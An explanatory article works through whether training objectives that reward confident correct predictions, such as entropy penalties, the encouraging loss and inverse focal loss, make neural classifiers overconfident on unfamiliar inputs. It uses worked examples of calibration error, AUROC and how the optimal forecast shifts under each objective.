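# Whether rewarding confident correct predictions in training makes models overconfident on unfamiliar inputs

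## What does it mean for a model to be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs into cats and dogs. Many classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and assign a probability to every class. The class with the highest probability is the model's answer, and that probability is its confidence. A model is overconfident when its confidence is higher than the rate at which its answers are correct. If a network assigns 90% confidence to each of 1,000 answers and only 700 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. For language models, the systems behind chatbots, confidence can mean either the probability they assign to the words of an answer or a percentage they generate when a user asks for one.

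Some training objectives include an extra reward for confidence, which goes mostly to answers the network already gets right. In use, the network will also receive kinds of input that its training never covered. Researchers call these unfamiliar inputs out-of-distribution (OOD). Familiar inputs come from the same source as the training examples. The extra reward acts only on familiar inputs, so its effect on confidence for unfamiliar ones is not obvious.

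### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and rabbit become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 keeps the classes in the same order but raises the probability of cat to 0.87.

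Small additions to the logits can thus change the output a lot. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) attributes many of the high confidences it reports to this exponential step. The probabilities also have to add up to 1 whatever the input is. A network that classifies images as cat, dog or rabbit has no output for "none of these" when it gets a photograph of a bus. The closest it can come is to give each class a probability of one third, which requires three equal logits, and networks seldom produce those.

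Training adjusts the network to lower a penalty. The standard penalty is the likelihood loss (also called cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood), which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. The loss is 0.41 if the picture above shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a rabbit. In the rabbit case, the loss would grow without limit as the probability on rabbit approached zero.

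The likelihood loss is a strictly proper scoring rule. By the definition in *Calibration in Context* (2026), that means its expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the true probabilities, and only then. Suppose that pictures with a certain kind of smudge carry the label "cat" 80% of the time and "dog" otherwise, and that the network gives cat a probability q. The average loss is

−0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q).

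The slope of this expression is −0.8/q + 0.2/(1 − q), which is zero only where 0.8(1 − q) = 0.2q, at q = 0.8. The loss there is 0.50, compared with 0.59 at q = 0.6, 0.54 at q = 0.9 and 0.93 at q = 0.99. Accuracy has no such optimum, because every q above 0.5 yields the answer "cat" and the same score of 80%. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) therefore lists accuracy among the measures that are not proper. A sharpening term is any change to the objective that rewards concentrated predictions more than the likelihood loss alone does. Adding one moves the best forecast in this example above 0.8.

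The result concerns averages over the whole distribution of labels, but a real training set is finite, and a large network can fit nearly all of it exactly. Each smudged picture appears in the training set with one label, so the loss for that picture is lowest at q = 1. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) offered this as an explanation for the overconfident image classifiers of the time. Once a network classifies almost every training example correctly, raising its confidence still lowers the loss. Overconfidence can therefore arise without a sharpening term, so an experiment on such terms needs a comparison network trained without one.

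### Measuring confidence

Entropy measures how spread out a single prediction is. It is the negative of the sum of each class's probability times its natural logarithm. The cat-dog-rabbit prediction above has an entropy of 0.83, compared with 1.10 for an even split across three classes and zero for a prediction that puts all the probability on one class.

Calibration, by contrast, is a property of many predictions together. A model is calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives at a confidence of 0.8 are correct, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by group size. If a model gets 48 of 60 predictions right at a confidence of 0.9 and 24 of 40 right at 0.6, the gaps are 0.1 and 0, and the ECE is 0.06.

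ECE is an imprecise measure of overconfidence because it counts underconfidence equally. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, also object that it treats a gap of 0.05 the same at every confidence level. A model that is overconfident by 0.05 makes 50 errors per 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.55, instead of the expected 45. At 0.95, it makes 10 errors instead of 5, which is twice as many. A single wrong answer at near-certain confidence barely changes the ECE of a large test set.

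The standard fix for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one number, the temperature, chosen to minimise the likelihood loss on held-out familiar examples. A temperature of 2 lowers the probability of cat from 0.67 to 0.51. Scaling keeps the classes in the same order, so accuracy does not change. Guo and colleagues used it to cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3% on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. However, a temperature chosen on familiar inputs may not calibrate the model on unfamiliar ones.

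Other measures depend only on how inputs rank by confidence. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. If the familiar inputs get 0.9 and 0.6 and the unfamiliar ones get 0.7 and 0.5, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. A score of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation. For language models, researchers mostly use the same calculation to compare confidence on correct and incorrect answers.

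FPR95 uses a single threshold, set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, and measures the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass. For example, if a threshold that passes 95% of digits also passes 30 out of 100 letters, the FPR95 is 30%. Not every paper defines it this way, which matters when comparing results. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) sets the threshold to catch 95% of unfamiliar inputs and reports the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged as unfamiliar.

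### What the right confidence would be

A model can be unsure for two broad reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. For example, a scrawl halfway between a 4 and a 9 stays ambiguous however many digits the network has trained on. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a network trained on a hundred dogs and one cat, which will be poor at recognizing cats until it trains on more of them. Unfamiliar inputs should raise epistemic uncertainty, but a softmax output of 0.5 looks the same for both kinds.

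The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is also less clear than it sounds. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use the two terms for too many different concepts. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case where no amount of further training data removes the uncertainty, but one observation from a different source does.

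The mildest unfamiliar inputs are damaged versions of familiar ones, such as photographs with blur or sensor noise. These still have a right answer, so the model's confidence should match its accuracy on them. If blur cuts accuracy from 95% to 60%, confidence should fall to about 60% too. Valdenegro-Toro reprints an example from Borszukovszki and colleagues (2025), who asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, where someone had taken a photograph of the Togetsukyo Bridge in Kyoto. Claude named the bridge from the sharp image, gave only the city at moderate blur, and answered Lake Como in Italy at heavy blur. Its stated confidence stayed between 60% and 90%. One photograph cannot establish an error rate, but confidence that hardly tracks the damage to an image is a sign of overconfidence.

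New classes are harder to reason about. Every answer that a cat-and-dog network can give to a picture of a fox is wrong, so by the definition of overconfidence the right confidence is zero. Softmax cannot get there: with K classes, the top probability never falls below 1/K. The best available output is the even split, and Hendrycks and colleagues use exactly that as the training target for images that belong to no listed class. They also argue that calibration should cover a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, since deployed systems face both. One consequence of the floor is that raw figures do not compare across tasks. An average confidence of 0.5 on foxes is the best a two-class network can do; from a thousand-class network it would be a gross error. (An unfamiliar breed of dog is a different matter, because "dog" is still correct.)

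Nonsense inputs, such as random pixels, have no right class either, so the model should again split its probability evenly among the classes. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random Gaussian noise to a network for handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. It was 86% on handwritten characters that were not digits, which look far more like the training data to a human eye. These results complicate Valdenegro-Toro's claim that inputs far from the training set are easy.

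It is hard to tell which inputs are unfamiliar to a language model, because its training text is vast and outsiders rarely know what is in it. A new subject is like the blurred photograph because its questions still have answers. If a model is trained on mathematics and then asked about medicine, its confidence should match its accuracy in medicine. Unanswerable questions are like the fox, except that a language model can write "I don't know". *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests whether models decline such questions. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) sorts the questions in that benchmark by what is wrong with them: a missing premise, a false premise, an answer nobody knows, a matter of taste, ambiguous wording, or a fact that has changed since training.

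The right level of confidence differs among these questions. If a question has a false premise, a model should put almost no confidence in a direct answer and considerable confidence in the reply that the premise is false. If the wording is ambiguous, it should spread probability across the possible readings. Such questions are also not always unfamiliar in the statistical sense, since the training data may have included many ambiguous ones.

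### Absolute confidence and separation

Suppose two networks classify handwritten digits. Each gets three digits, which it classifies correctly, and three letters, which belong to none of its classes.

| | Confidence on the digits | Confidence on the letters | Average on the letters | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.99, 0.98, 0.96 | 0.93, 0.90, 0.84 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Network B | 0.16, 0.13, 0.11 | 0.15, 0.14, 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

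Network A is badly overconfident on the letters, with an average of 0.89 and no correct answers. It nevertheless ranks every letter below every digit, and a filter that rejects anything under 0.95 would work perfectly. Network B stays close to the floor of 0.10 on the letters, about as modest as a ten-class network can be, yet only four of its nine digit-letter pairs are in the right order, and no threshold will sort them. (It is also far too unsure about the digits.)

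Real networks can behave like network A. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier averaged 83% confidence on uniform random noise, where every answer was wrong, but it still separated the noise from real digits with an AUROC of 0.99.

Whether poor calibration or poor ranking matters more depends on how the confidence score is used. A doctor who reads "93%" as a 93% chance of being right needs that figure to be accurate. An automatic filter with a well-chosen threshold only needs correct answers to score higher than wrong ones. Martin-Maroto and colleagues prove that any strictly increasing rescaling of confidence leaves AUROC unchanged, so a good AUROC is no evidence of calibration. A low ECE doesn't guarantee good ranking either. A model that gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, has an ECE of zero, but its scores can't distinguish correct answers from wrong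 ones.

With two classes, temperature scaling is a strictly increasing rescaling of confidence, so it keeps inputs in the same order. With more than two, it can reorder some inputs, because the new top probability also depends on how the remaining probability was divided among the other classes. The effect on detecting unfamiliar inputs can be small. In *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* (2024), temperature scaling improved detection by at most 1%. The paper also notes that good calibration on familiar inputs does not necessarily predict how confidence will behave on unfamiliar ones.

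The literature does not always distinguish between calibration and discrimination. *CSI* (2020) reports both ECE on familiar inputs and AUROC for detecting unfamiliar ones as calibration. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports AUROC instead of ECE because the percentages that language models state are often on the wrong scale. AUROC is a sensible choice for comparing signals, but it cannot show whether a model is overconfident.

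### Three claims in one question

The worry that rewarding confident correct predictions makes models overconfident on unfamiliar inputs therefore bundles together three claims, each with its own test:

- The reward raises confidence on familiar inputs.
- It raises confidence on unfamiliar inputs.
- It makes familiar and unfamiliar inputs harder to tell apart.

Suppose a network trained on digits starts with confidences of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60 on three digits and 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30 on three letters. If a sharpening term raises the digits to 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 and leaves the letters unchanged, only confidence on familiar inputs has risen, which is an improvement if the network was underconfident before. If the letters also rise, to 0.92, 0.88 and 0.84, the network has become much more overconfident on them, but the AUROC for separating digits from letters by confidence is still 1. If the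 digits instead end at 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90 and the letters at 0.97, 0.93 and 0.50, the AUROC drops to 0.67 and all three claims hold.

The claims are partly dependent. Separation, as measured by AUROC, can get worse only if the model becomes less confident on some familiar inputs or more confident on some unfamiliar ones.

To show that a model has become more overconfident on blurred photographs or new subjects, a study has to report both confidence and accuracy. Accuracy may have risen along with confidence, and overconfidence can also grow because accuracy fell while confidence stayed the same. When none of the listed classes is right, accuracy is always zero, so any increase in confidence is an increase in overconfidence.

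## Which training terms reward confidence, and what do they ask for?

Researchers have proposed sharpening terms to learn from unlabelled pictures, to raise accuracy and, in one group's case, to improve calibration. The easiest way to compare the formulas is to work out, on a small problem with a known answer, which probability would give the best average score if the network could output any probability.

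### The formulas

Let p be the probability that the network gives to the labelled class, so that the likelihood loss on one example is −ln p.

The most direct sharpening term is an entropy penalty. It adds a multiple of H, the entropy of the whole prediction:

loss = −ln p + βH.

A larger β penalises spread-out predictions more heavily. Grandvalet and Bengio (2004), in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, proposed minimising entropy to make use of training sets in which only some examples have labels. H does not depend on the label, so the penalty also works on unlabelled images. According to *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018), the aim is to move the boundary between classes away from data points, because a network's predictions are necessarily spread out near the boundary. But a large network can lower its entropy without that benefit,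 by bending the boundary around a few individual points or, as *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) points out, by outputting large logits.

The encouraging loss pays for confidence only in the labelled class. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Well-Classified Examples are Underestimated in Classification with Deep Neural Networks*, define it as

loss = −ln p + ln(1 − p).

The second term is a bonus. It is close to zero for small p, reaches −2.3 at p = 0.9 and −4.6 at p = 0.99, and has no lower limit. Training recipes designed for the likelihood loss don't always cope with this, so there is also a conservative version with a parameter LE, the point where the logarithmic curve ends. Up to p = LE the bonus is the same as before. Beyond LE it continues along a straight line:

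loss = −ln p + ln(1 − LE) − (p − LE)/(1 − LE).

With LE = 0.75, the bonus can never go below −2.39. Setting LE = 1 gives back the full loss.

Inverse focal loss multiplies the likelihood loss by a weight that grows with confidence:

loss = −(1 + p)^γ ln p.

Inverse focal loss comes from *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), in which Wang, Feng and Zhang wanted networks that temperature scaling could calibrate well after training. They had found that methods for restraining confidence, such as label smoothing (training towards targets slightly below 1), compress the logits of easy and hard pictures into one narrow range, and that rescaling cannot separate them afterwards. They therefore tried encouraging confidence instead. Flipping the sign of the existing methods made accuracy collapse or training fail, even at small strengths. Reversing focal loss worked better. Focal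 loss, −(1 − p)^γ ln p, reduces the weight of examples that the network already classifies well.

Expected accuracy comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does. Suppose the network draws its answer at random according to its own probabilities and receives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Its average reward is then p. (Unlike ordinary test accuracy, it rises when the network becomes surer of a correct answer.)

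Some supervised losses contain a diluted form of this reward. Leng, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *PolyLoss*, expanded −ln p into the series (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 and so on, then changed the weight of the leading term. The result is

loss = −ln p + ε(1 − p),

which for positive ε is the likelihood loss plus a bonus for expected accuracy. The encouraging loss with LE = 0 is the same thing with ε = 1, apart from a constant.

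### The best forecast when labels are noisy

Of the smudged pictures described earlier, 80% are labelled "cat" and the rest "dog". If the network gives "cat" a probability of q, then p is q for pictures labelled "cat" and 1 − q for those labelled "dog". The best q gives the lowest average loss over these pictures.

The likelihood loss is lowest at q = 0.8, as before, and the slope of its average is (q − 0.8)/(q(1 − q)). The entropy penalty subtracts β ln(q/(1 − q)) from that slope, so the best q has to satisfy

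(q − 0.8)/(q(1 − q)) = β ln(q/(1 − q)).

With β = 0.5 and q = 0.90, the left side is 1.11 and the right side is 1.10, so the solution is just below 0.90.

The average inverse focal loss with γ = 1 is −0.8(1 + q) ln q − 0.2(2 − q) ln(1 − q). Its slope is −0.03 at q = 0.89 and 0.13 at q = 0.90, so the loss is lowest when q is about 0.89.

For the encouraging loss with LE = 0.75, the cat pictures are on the straight part of the bonus and the dog pictures are on the curve. The slope works out at

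0.2/(1 − q) − 0.6/q − 3.2,

which is zero at about q = 0.95. The full encouraging loss has no such balance point. Its average is

0.8(−ln q + ln(1 − q)) + 0.2(−ln(1 − q) + ln q) = −0.6 ln(q/(1 − q)),

and this keeps falling as q approaches 1. In practice Zhao and colleagues stop the logarithm at a tiny value such as 0.00001, which puts the best q within about a hundred-thousandth of 1.

Suppose one of two classes is correct 80% of the time, and the network gives it probability q. The expected accuracy is then 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q), or 0.2 + 0.6q. This is highest at q = 1, where it equals 0.8. At q = 0.8, which matches the true probability, it is only 0.68.

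The table adds a few other settings, along with the results for pictures whose label is a coin flip.

| Objective | Best q, label "cat" 80% of the time | Best q, label "cat" 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood loss | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| PolyLoss, ε = 2 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Entropy penalty, β = 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Entropy penalty, β = 2 | 0.98 | 0.10 or 0.90 |
| Inverse focal loss, γ = 1 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
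| Inverse focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.95 | 0.21 or 0.79 |
| Encouraging loss, LE = 0.75 | 0.95 | anything from 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Full encouraging loss | 1 | anything |
| Expected accuracy | 1 | anything |

In the 80% case, the best forecast is above 0.8 in every row except the first, so the likelihood loss in that row is the only proper scoring rule in the table.

The coin flip shows that a sharpening term can produce confidence that the data don't support. At q = 0.5, the second derivative of the likelihood loss is 4 and that of the entropy is −4, so adding β times the entropy gives a total of 4(1 − β). If β is below 1, the even split is still a minimum. If β is above 1, it becomes a local maximum, and a small move towards either answer lowers the loss. With β = 2, the average loss is 2.08 at an even split and 1.85 at q = 0.9 or 0.1. A network that minimised this loss would assign about 90% probability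 to one answer and be right half the time, and the data would not determine which answer it favoured.

Inverse focal loss behaves the same way once γ exceeds about 1.6. In *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026) chose a γ of 2 or 3 for three of their four networks after tuning it on held-out images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes.

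The milder settings distort probabilities but preserve their order, so someone who knew the mapping could reverse it. For example, an entropy penalty with β = 0.5 turns 60% into 68% and 80% into 90%. The full encouraging loss and expected accuracy turn every two-class probability above 50% into 100%. A picture with a 51% chance of being a cat would get the same output as one with a 99% chance, and no later rescaling could separate them. Real training usually stops before it reaches this extreme.

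### How hard each objective pushes

Training changes the logits in small steps, and the size of each step depends on the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with the logit. Raising the correct logit slightly raises p by p(1 − p) times as much. The likelihood loss has a slope of −1/p, so its gradient on the correct logit is

−(1/p) × p(1 − p) = p − 1.

With cross-entropy, the slope of the loss with respect to the logit is −(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. This slope shrinks as the network becomes confident, from −0.5 at p = 0.5 to −0.01 at p = 0.99. The slope of the full encouraging loss with respect to p is −1/p − 1/(1 − p) = −1/(p(1 − p)). Multiplying by p(1 − p) converts this to the slope with respect to the logit, which is −1 at every p. A picture that the network already classifies correctly with 99.99% confidence therefore raises its logit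 as strongly as one that it gets wrong.

| Gradient on the correct logit | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood loss | −0.90 | −0.50 | −0.10 | −0.010 |
| Entropy penalty, β = 0.5, two classes | −0.80 | −0.50 | −0.20 | −0.033 |
| Inverse focal loss, γ = 1 | −0.78 | −0.58 | −0.18 | −0.020 |
| Encouraging loss, LE = 0.75 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.46 | −0.050 |
| Full encouraging loss | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
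| Expected accuracy | −0.09 | −0.25 | −0.09 | −0.010 |

(The last row treats the reward as a loss of 1 − p.) The gradients all shrink toward zero near p = 1, except that of the full encouraging loss. At p = 0.99, though, the gradient is still three times as large for the entropy penalty as for the likelihood loss, and five times as large for the conservative encouraging loss. Zhou and colleagues advise against setting γ above 3.5 for inverse focal loss. At slightly larger values, its gradient changes sign around p = 0.28, so training would make the correct answer less likely.

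Expected accuracy has the most extreme best forecast in the earlier table, even though its push is never stronger than that of the likelihood loss. This is because a confident mistake loses at most one point of reward under expected accuracy, whereas its likelihood loss has no upper limit. Suppose a network gives 0.99 to cat on all the smudged pictures. Under the likelihood loss, the 80% labelled "cat" push the cat logit up with an average force of 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008, and the 20% labelled "dog" push it down with 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.198, so confidence falls. Under expected accuracy, every picture has the same weak push of 0.0099, so the more numerous "cat" labels outweigh the "dog" labels and confidence keeps rising.

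Reinforcement learning researchers reward high entropy to stop a system from settling too early on one course of action. In *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017) extended this idea to ordinary classifiers by subtracting βH from the likelihood loss instead of adding it. In the 80% example with β = 0.5, this lowers the best forecast to 0.71.

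### When the network fits every training label

Early in training, it matters whether a term rewards all confidence or only confidence in the correct label. If a network assigns a probability of 0.9 to "dog" for a picture labelled "cat", the entropy penalty alone would push that probability higher, while the bonus in the encouraging loss favours "cat". The first column of the gradient table shows that, at p = 0.1, the entropy penalty weakens the correction from −0.90 to −0.80.

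Once a network fits all its training labels, rewarding confidence in correct answers is the same as rewarding confidence in whatever it answers, because its top class on every training picture is the labelled one. Training counts an answer as correct if it matches the label, even when the label is wrong. Suppose a training picture shows a cat but is labelled "dog". As long as the network answers "cat", the encouraging loss works against that answer. But a large network can eventually memorise the wrong label. Wang and colleagues describe how networks tend to learn easy examples first and fit the hard ones later, and mislabelled pictures are presumably among the hardest. Once the network answers "dog", the bonus rewards more confidence in that wrong answer.

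Memorisation also undermines the 80% example. Once the network can tell the smudged pictures apart, every objective in the tables, like the plain likelihood loss, is optimised by p = 1 on each of them. The sharpening terms then affect only how strongly training pushes p towards 1.

Once a network has fitted all the labels, the loss does not lower its confidence on any training picture, and the 80% figure no longer appears in its outputs on the training set. Its output for a new smudged picture depends on how it generalises from the ones it memorised.

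### The case for sharpening

Zhao and colleagues see the fading gradient of the likelihood loss as a waste. All the pictures pass through the same layers, which extract features that the last layer uses to choose a class. A picture that is already classified well could still help to improve those features, but its gradient, p − 1, is so close to zero that it contributes almost nothing. To test this, they trained ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with each loss. They then froze the features and trained a new last layer with the ordinary likelihood loss. Accuracy was 92.98% with features from the encouraging loss and 91.69% with features from the likelihood loss. Since the last layer was trained the same way in both cases, the features from the encouraging loss must have been better.

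The second argument for the encouraging loss concerns margins. The margin of an example is the logit of its label minus the highest other logit, and classifiers with large margins on the training set tend to generalise well. At p = 0.99, the full encouraging loss widens the margin a hundred times faster than the likelihood loss does. On CIFAR-10, it moved the centre of the margin distribution from about 15 to about 50. A network can triple all its margins by tripling its logits, without changing any of its answers, so this increase is weaker evidence of better generalisation than it seems. Accuracy on inputs altered to cause mistakes is more informative. When an automated method altered handwritten digits by up to 0.1 per pixel, accuracy was 79.3% with the encouraging loss and 74.9% without it.

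The encouraging loss improved accuracy modestly across several tasks. On ImageNet, about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, it raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 75.49% to 76.43%, averaged over five runs. On CIFAR-100, the same network improved from 74.39% to 75.80%. The gain was larger on iNaturalist 2018, where some species have far more pictures than others. A version of the loss that applied the bonus only above p = 0.5 raised accuracy from 64.3% to 66.3% overall, and from 59.8% to 62.6% on the rarest species. Doubling the step size of the likelihood loss lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, so larger training steps do not explain the improvement.

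Two details of the evaluation favor the new loss. The headline figures seem to use the best LE for each task, and each run is scored by its best accuracy on the test set. The likelihood loss has no LE to choose, so it had fewer chances to score well by chance. Accuracy tended to peak between LE = 0.5 and LE = 0.75, not at the strongest reward. On machine translation, LE = 1 made the gradients more than five times as large and the translations worse.

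Leng and colleagues found a similar gain with their own loss, which raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.3% to 76.7%. On a larger version with 21,841 classes, ε = 2 raised accuracy from 45.8% to 46.4%, while ε = −1, which rewards lower confidence, lowered it by 0.9 points. They attribute this to the network being underconfident on that dataset. In object detection on COCO, where the network was overconfident, ε = −1 raised the average recall of its bounding boxes from 47.2% to 49.7%.

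Pereyra and colleagues also improved accuracy by making predictions less confident. Their penalty on confidence cut the error of a 40-layer network on CIFAR-10 from 7.04% to 6.77%. So the likelihood loss does not always give the best accuracy, and whether a network needs more or less confidence depends on the task.

### The effect on familiar pictures

The losses raise confidence on familiar inputs, as the formulas predict. Leng and colleagues found that the average p during training rose with positive ε and fell with negative ε. Zhao and colleagues report that networks trained with the encouraging loss are more confident and, on CIFAR-10, less well calibrated. ECE there was 3.1% for the likelihood loss, 4.2% with LE = 0.75 and 6.2% for the full loss. On handwritten digits, where nearly every answer is correct and extra confidence therefore does little harm, ECE went from 0.5% to 0.4%.

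Zhou and colleagues compared inverse focal loss with the likelihood loss on ten combinations of network and dataset. Inverse focal loss gave a higher ECE in all ten, for example 10.7% instead of 7.2% for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. It gave higher accuracy in six and lower accuracy in four. They describe the inverse focal networks as underconfident, but the temperatures they fitted afterwards are all above 1, which means the networks' predictions had to be made less confident.

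Wang and colleagues claimed that inverse focal loss would give better calibration after temperature scaling had corrected the overall level of confidence, not straight after training. In their experiments it did on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but not on house numbers or newsgroup posts. The newer comparison by Zhou and colleagues doesn't support this claim. After temperature scaling, the likelihood loss still had a lower class-by-class calibration error in eight of their ten combinations, although the gaps on CIFAR-100 were tiny.

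## Why does the loss not settle confidence away from the training data?

Training computes the loss from the network's outputs on the training examples. It involves no output for a fox or a page of random pixels, unless somebody has put such pictures in the training set, and a sharpening term does not change this. The argument that something other than the loss decides confidence on unfamiliar inputs runs as follows:

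- The loss is an average over the training inputs.
- Two networks that give the same outputs on every training input therefore have the same loss, however much they differ elsewhere.
- A large network can represent many functions that agree on the training inputs and differ elsewhere.
- The choice among those functions therefore falls to the architecture (the arrangement of layers and operations), the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and the random values that the weights start from.

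### Where the argument could fail

Real training objectives often include more than an average over training inputs. Weight decay, for instance, penalizes the squares of the weights, so two networks with identical outputs on the training set can have different total losses. The training set can also include images that belong to none of the classes, as in the work of Hendrycks and colleagues. If someone applied an entropy penalty to unlabelled web images that included foxes, the loss would directly reward confidence about foxes.

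The argument also needs a network with freedom to spare. A straight line has none left once it has to pass through two points. Neural networks usually have plenty. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) started from one trained recurrent network and moved through the space of weights to three others, all of which kept an accuracy of at least 0.99 on the training distribution. The training inputs were sequences of pulses. When the pulses became much stronger than in training, one of the three lost accuracy and the others did not. (The test measured accuracy, not confidence.)

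Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, used this freedom to detect unfamiliar inputs to models that classify rows of a table. They briefly retrain the last part of the model to stay correct on some familiar labelled rows while contradicting its own earlier answers on a new batch. These two aims conflict if the new batch is also familiar. The conflict was weaker for unfamiliar batches on nine of the ten datasets where they measured it. So the familiar data do constrain the model's answers on unfamiliar inputs, but less tightly than on familiar ones.

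A more difficult objection is that the argument also applies to new photographs of cats. These are not training inputs either, so the loss does not strictly determine a network's confidence on them, yet networks usually classify them well. Whatever makes networks generalise to new cats could also make them behave sensibly on foxes, so the argument shows only that the loss does not guarantee sensible behaviour there.

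The loss can still affect confidence on unfamiliar inputs. The optimiser follows the gradient of the loss, so a different loss can lead to different weights, including weights that affect predictions only on unfamiliar inputs.

### An example with two weights

Take a model with two classes, positive and negative, and a single logit

z = w1·x1 + w2·x2.

The probability of the positive class is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The training set has a positive example at (1, 0) and a negative one at (−1, 0). Since x2 is zero in both, w2 has no effect on the loss. The gradient with respect to w2 is therefore zero, and gradient descent leaves w2 at its initial value.

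Suppose a sharpening term causes w1 to double from 2 to 4 during training. The table gives the confidence before and after this change for two possible values of w2.

| Input | w1 = 2, w2 = 0 | w1 = 4, w2 = 0 | w1 = 2, w2 = 0.5 | w1 = 4, w2 = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), in the training set | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| (5, 0) | 0.99995 | above 0.99999 | 0.99995 | above 0.99999 |
| (0.1, 5) | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
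| (0, 5) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

At (5, 0) the model was almost certain before any sharpening. Whether that counts as overconfidence depends on what actually determines the class that far from the training data. If the sign of x1 decides the class everywhere, the model is right to be certain. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) gives a case where distance from the data is a poor guide to ignorance. The task has an exact mathematical rule, and anyone who had recovered it could answer 56.3% of the distant test questions from the training data alone. Those same questions scored as the most uncertain on distance-based measures.

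The sharpening does not change the prediction at (0, 5), which depends on w2. The training data contain no information about w2, so a model with w2 = 0 and one with w2 = 0.5 have exactly the same loss, but at (0, 5) the first splits its probability evenly and the second is 92% confident. With weight decay, w2 would shrink towards zero, because the training data give no gradient to oppose it.

Sharpening even improves the ranking when w2 = 0.5. Before sharpening, the model is more confident at (0, 5) than on its training examples, and afterwards it is less confident at (0, 5) than on those examples.

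This model is too simple in one respect: familiar and unfamiliar inputs to a deep network share most of their weights. Multiplying the whole logit by a third weight s is enough to show what sharing does:

z = s(w1·x1 + w2·x2).

At the starting values s = 1, w1 = 2 and w2 = 0.3, the confidence at (0, 5) is 0.82. Training can raise the logit at (1, 0) from 2 to 4 by doubling w1, which leaves the confidence at (0, 5) unchanged, or by doubling s, which raises that confidence to 0.95. Both solutions have the same loss. Gradient descent with small steps ends up between them, because the gradient on s is proportional to w1 and the gradient on w1 is proportional to s, which keeps w1² − s² at 3. When the logit at (1, 0) reaches 4, s is 1.66, w1 is 2.40, and the confidence at (0, 5) is 0.92.

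The model follows that same path under the likelihood loss and under any sharpening term that keeps pushing the training logit up. The loss affects only how fast and how far the model moves. How much this also raises confidence at (0, 5) depends on how the model shares its weights and on their initial values.

### When every logit grows by the same factor

The simplest kind of spillover multiplies every logit by the same number c, greater than 1. With two classes, confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−|z|)), which rises with |z|, so the scaling keeps inputs in the same order of confidence, as temperature scaling does. AUROC therefore does not change, and neither does FPR95, because its threshold moves with the familiar inputs.

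Doubling all the logits does not change how inputs rank by confidence, but it does change which ones pass a fixed threshold. A confidence of 0.9 corresponds to |z| = ln 9, or 2.20. After the doubling, every input that used to have |z| above 1.10, or a confidence above 0.75, exceeds 0.9. A filter set at 0.9 before the doubling would therefore let more unfamiliar inputs through.

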